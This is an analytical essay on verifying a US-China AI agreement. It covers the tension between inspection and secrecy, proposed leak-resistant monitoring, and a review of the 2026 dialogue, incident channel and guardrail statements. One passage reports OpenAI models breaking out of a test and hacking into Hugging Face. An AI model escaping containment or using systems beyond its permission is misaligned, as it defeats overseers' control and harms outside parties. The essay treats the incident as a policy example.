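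### Access that reassures and exposes

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required visits by inspectors, who could also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, a result to which other disagreements also contributed. Daley stresses that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

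The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this conflict is why arms control is so rare. According to Daley, they argue that a state needs enough access to tell whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later war. The conflict is sharpest when outside observation isn't enough and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

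Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biological weapons to show how much the technology matters. A missile silo is large and immobile, and it has no civilian use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspecting it may also reveal a company's trade secrets. Daley notes that this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate, although disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed.

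An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but one hall may serve paying customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, the monitor would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks were and how a leading laboratory organises training.

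Washington and Beijing have different secrets to protect. The owner of Colossus 2 has already disclosed its chip numbers to investors, so Beijing would learn little from an inventory. American laboratories have more to fear from a close look at their training methods. Much less is public about data centres in China, so the inventory itself could be sensitive there. A deal that gave each side identical access might therefore seem unfair to both.

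#### How better analysis can prevent agreement

Satellites and automated analysis should make it possible to verify more with fewer visits. Daley accepts this but argues that the same tools can extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with data on power use, hiring and publications, those reports might reveal when its next model was due. The watched state must also consider what a rival could infer from stored records in a few years, with better tools.

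Suppose we could score access from 0 to 100. The monitoring state needs at least 40 to feel safe, and the watched state will allow up to 50, so they can agree on anything in between. Better analysis then lets the monitoring state manage with 30. But the watched state, knowing that its rival can now learn more from each record, will allow only 25, so the two can no longer agree.

Domestic politics can make matters worse. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that governments and their critics decide politically what counts as adequate. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of hiding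 a run as proof that verification had failed. Meeting their demands would take more access, which would revive the fear of spying.

Better monitoring can make agreement harder, but the argument does not show that it usually will. In the example, the result depends on whether the watched state's limit falls faster than the monitor's requirement. Nobody has measured either for AI. Even without an agreement, rivals can use better analysis on satellite images and intercepted messages, so refusing one protects fewer secrets as outside monitoring improves.

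#### Daley's remedies

Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means designing the monitoring system to confirm compliance while revealing little else. Engineers would specify what each tool could reveal and test how much leaked when a rival asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. The watched state could check what the secretariat had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but have not shown that the method would withstand a hostile state.

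Daley also wants independent experts to test claims about cheating before politicians use them. The experts would agree in advance on the methods a cheater might use, disclose their funding, repeat each other's work and publish their margins of error. A panel trusted by both governments could keep the details secret so that nobody could learn how to cheat from its reports.

Joint tests could begin before treaty talks. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so Daley suggests short test cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

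If a monitor finds a forbidden run only after the developer has copied the finished model, the warning comes too late. The remedy is continuous reporting during training, with a rapid way to challenge suspicious records. Penalties would rise in steps, from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it, which seems realistic, since no design can force two governments to trust the same panel.

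### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have no agreement like Daley's, but they opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place within their regular trade consultations. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

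President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both sides announced the channel in statements, though China's gave few details. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) describes the talks using "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while Xinhua's list calls them the "AI Dialogue".

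US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out larger plans on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls the guardrails "minimum" rather than "joint". The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).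 Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

China's account is more general. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi says the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions an agreed plan to draw up steps towards "strategic stability". A Chinese official could endorse all this without accepting a limit on any particular weapon.

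The table rates each step as a signal of restraint. It includes the new American chip limits because they came in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

| Step | Cost | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials' time | Only whether officials attend |
| Incident channel | Low to set up, higher to use | Partly, if an incident later becomes public |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some, since methods show what testers can detect | Partly, by trying them on published models |
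| "Joint guardrails" | None so far | No, because neither side has defined them |
| Humans in military decisions | None in peacetime | Hardly at all |
| US limits on chips and rented computing | Lost business for American companies | Yes, through sales and rentals |

The incident channel is the most useful of the diplomatic steps. Setting it up proves little, but a government that reports its own accident before anyone else finds out gives some evidence of its intentions, because it accepts embarrassment and may reveal a secret. For example, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face in July, an early alert to Beijing would have been a modest sign of good faith. If an incident came to light that the government responsible had not reported, that would count against it.

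That test requires a definition of a reportable incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. A workable rule might require a report within 72 hours whenever a model gains access to an outside computer system without permission. Until the governments agree on such a rule, neither can show that the other has failed to report.

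A quarrel over tariffs could end the dialogue, because the first round took place inside the trade consultations. An analyst should therefore check the state of trade talks before treating a cancelled round as a sign of a crash programme.

The military agreement is the weakest signal. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and later limited it to major operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. A human could be "involved" by planning an operation for weeks or by pressing a button two seconds after a computer recommended it, and a foreign observer could not tell which. The agreement also does not cover a race to AGI, since a government could build superintelligence as fast as possible and still require an officer to approve each attack.

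Public statements about guardrails have been equally weak evidence of a state's aims. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Eight weeks later he said the two countries needed guardrails. Roytburg points out that Xi's line about human control closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. A government with a crash programme could repeat such a line as easily as a government without one.

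A Chinese analyst who ranked signs by their cost to the United States would give more weight to the chip limits. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The rules cost American companies business, and Chinese customers can see the effects directly. The rules show that Washington wants to slow Chinese AI, but not why. Bessent described the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but a government seeking dominance would restrict the same chips.

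Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments then publish the same sentence on human control of military decisions, each will find it harder to deny the promise later. Washington could go further, as Patell and Guest suggest, by writing restraint into the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Chinese officials could read the directive and follow any later changes to it.
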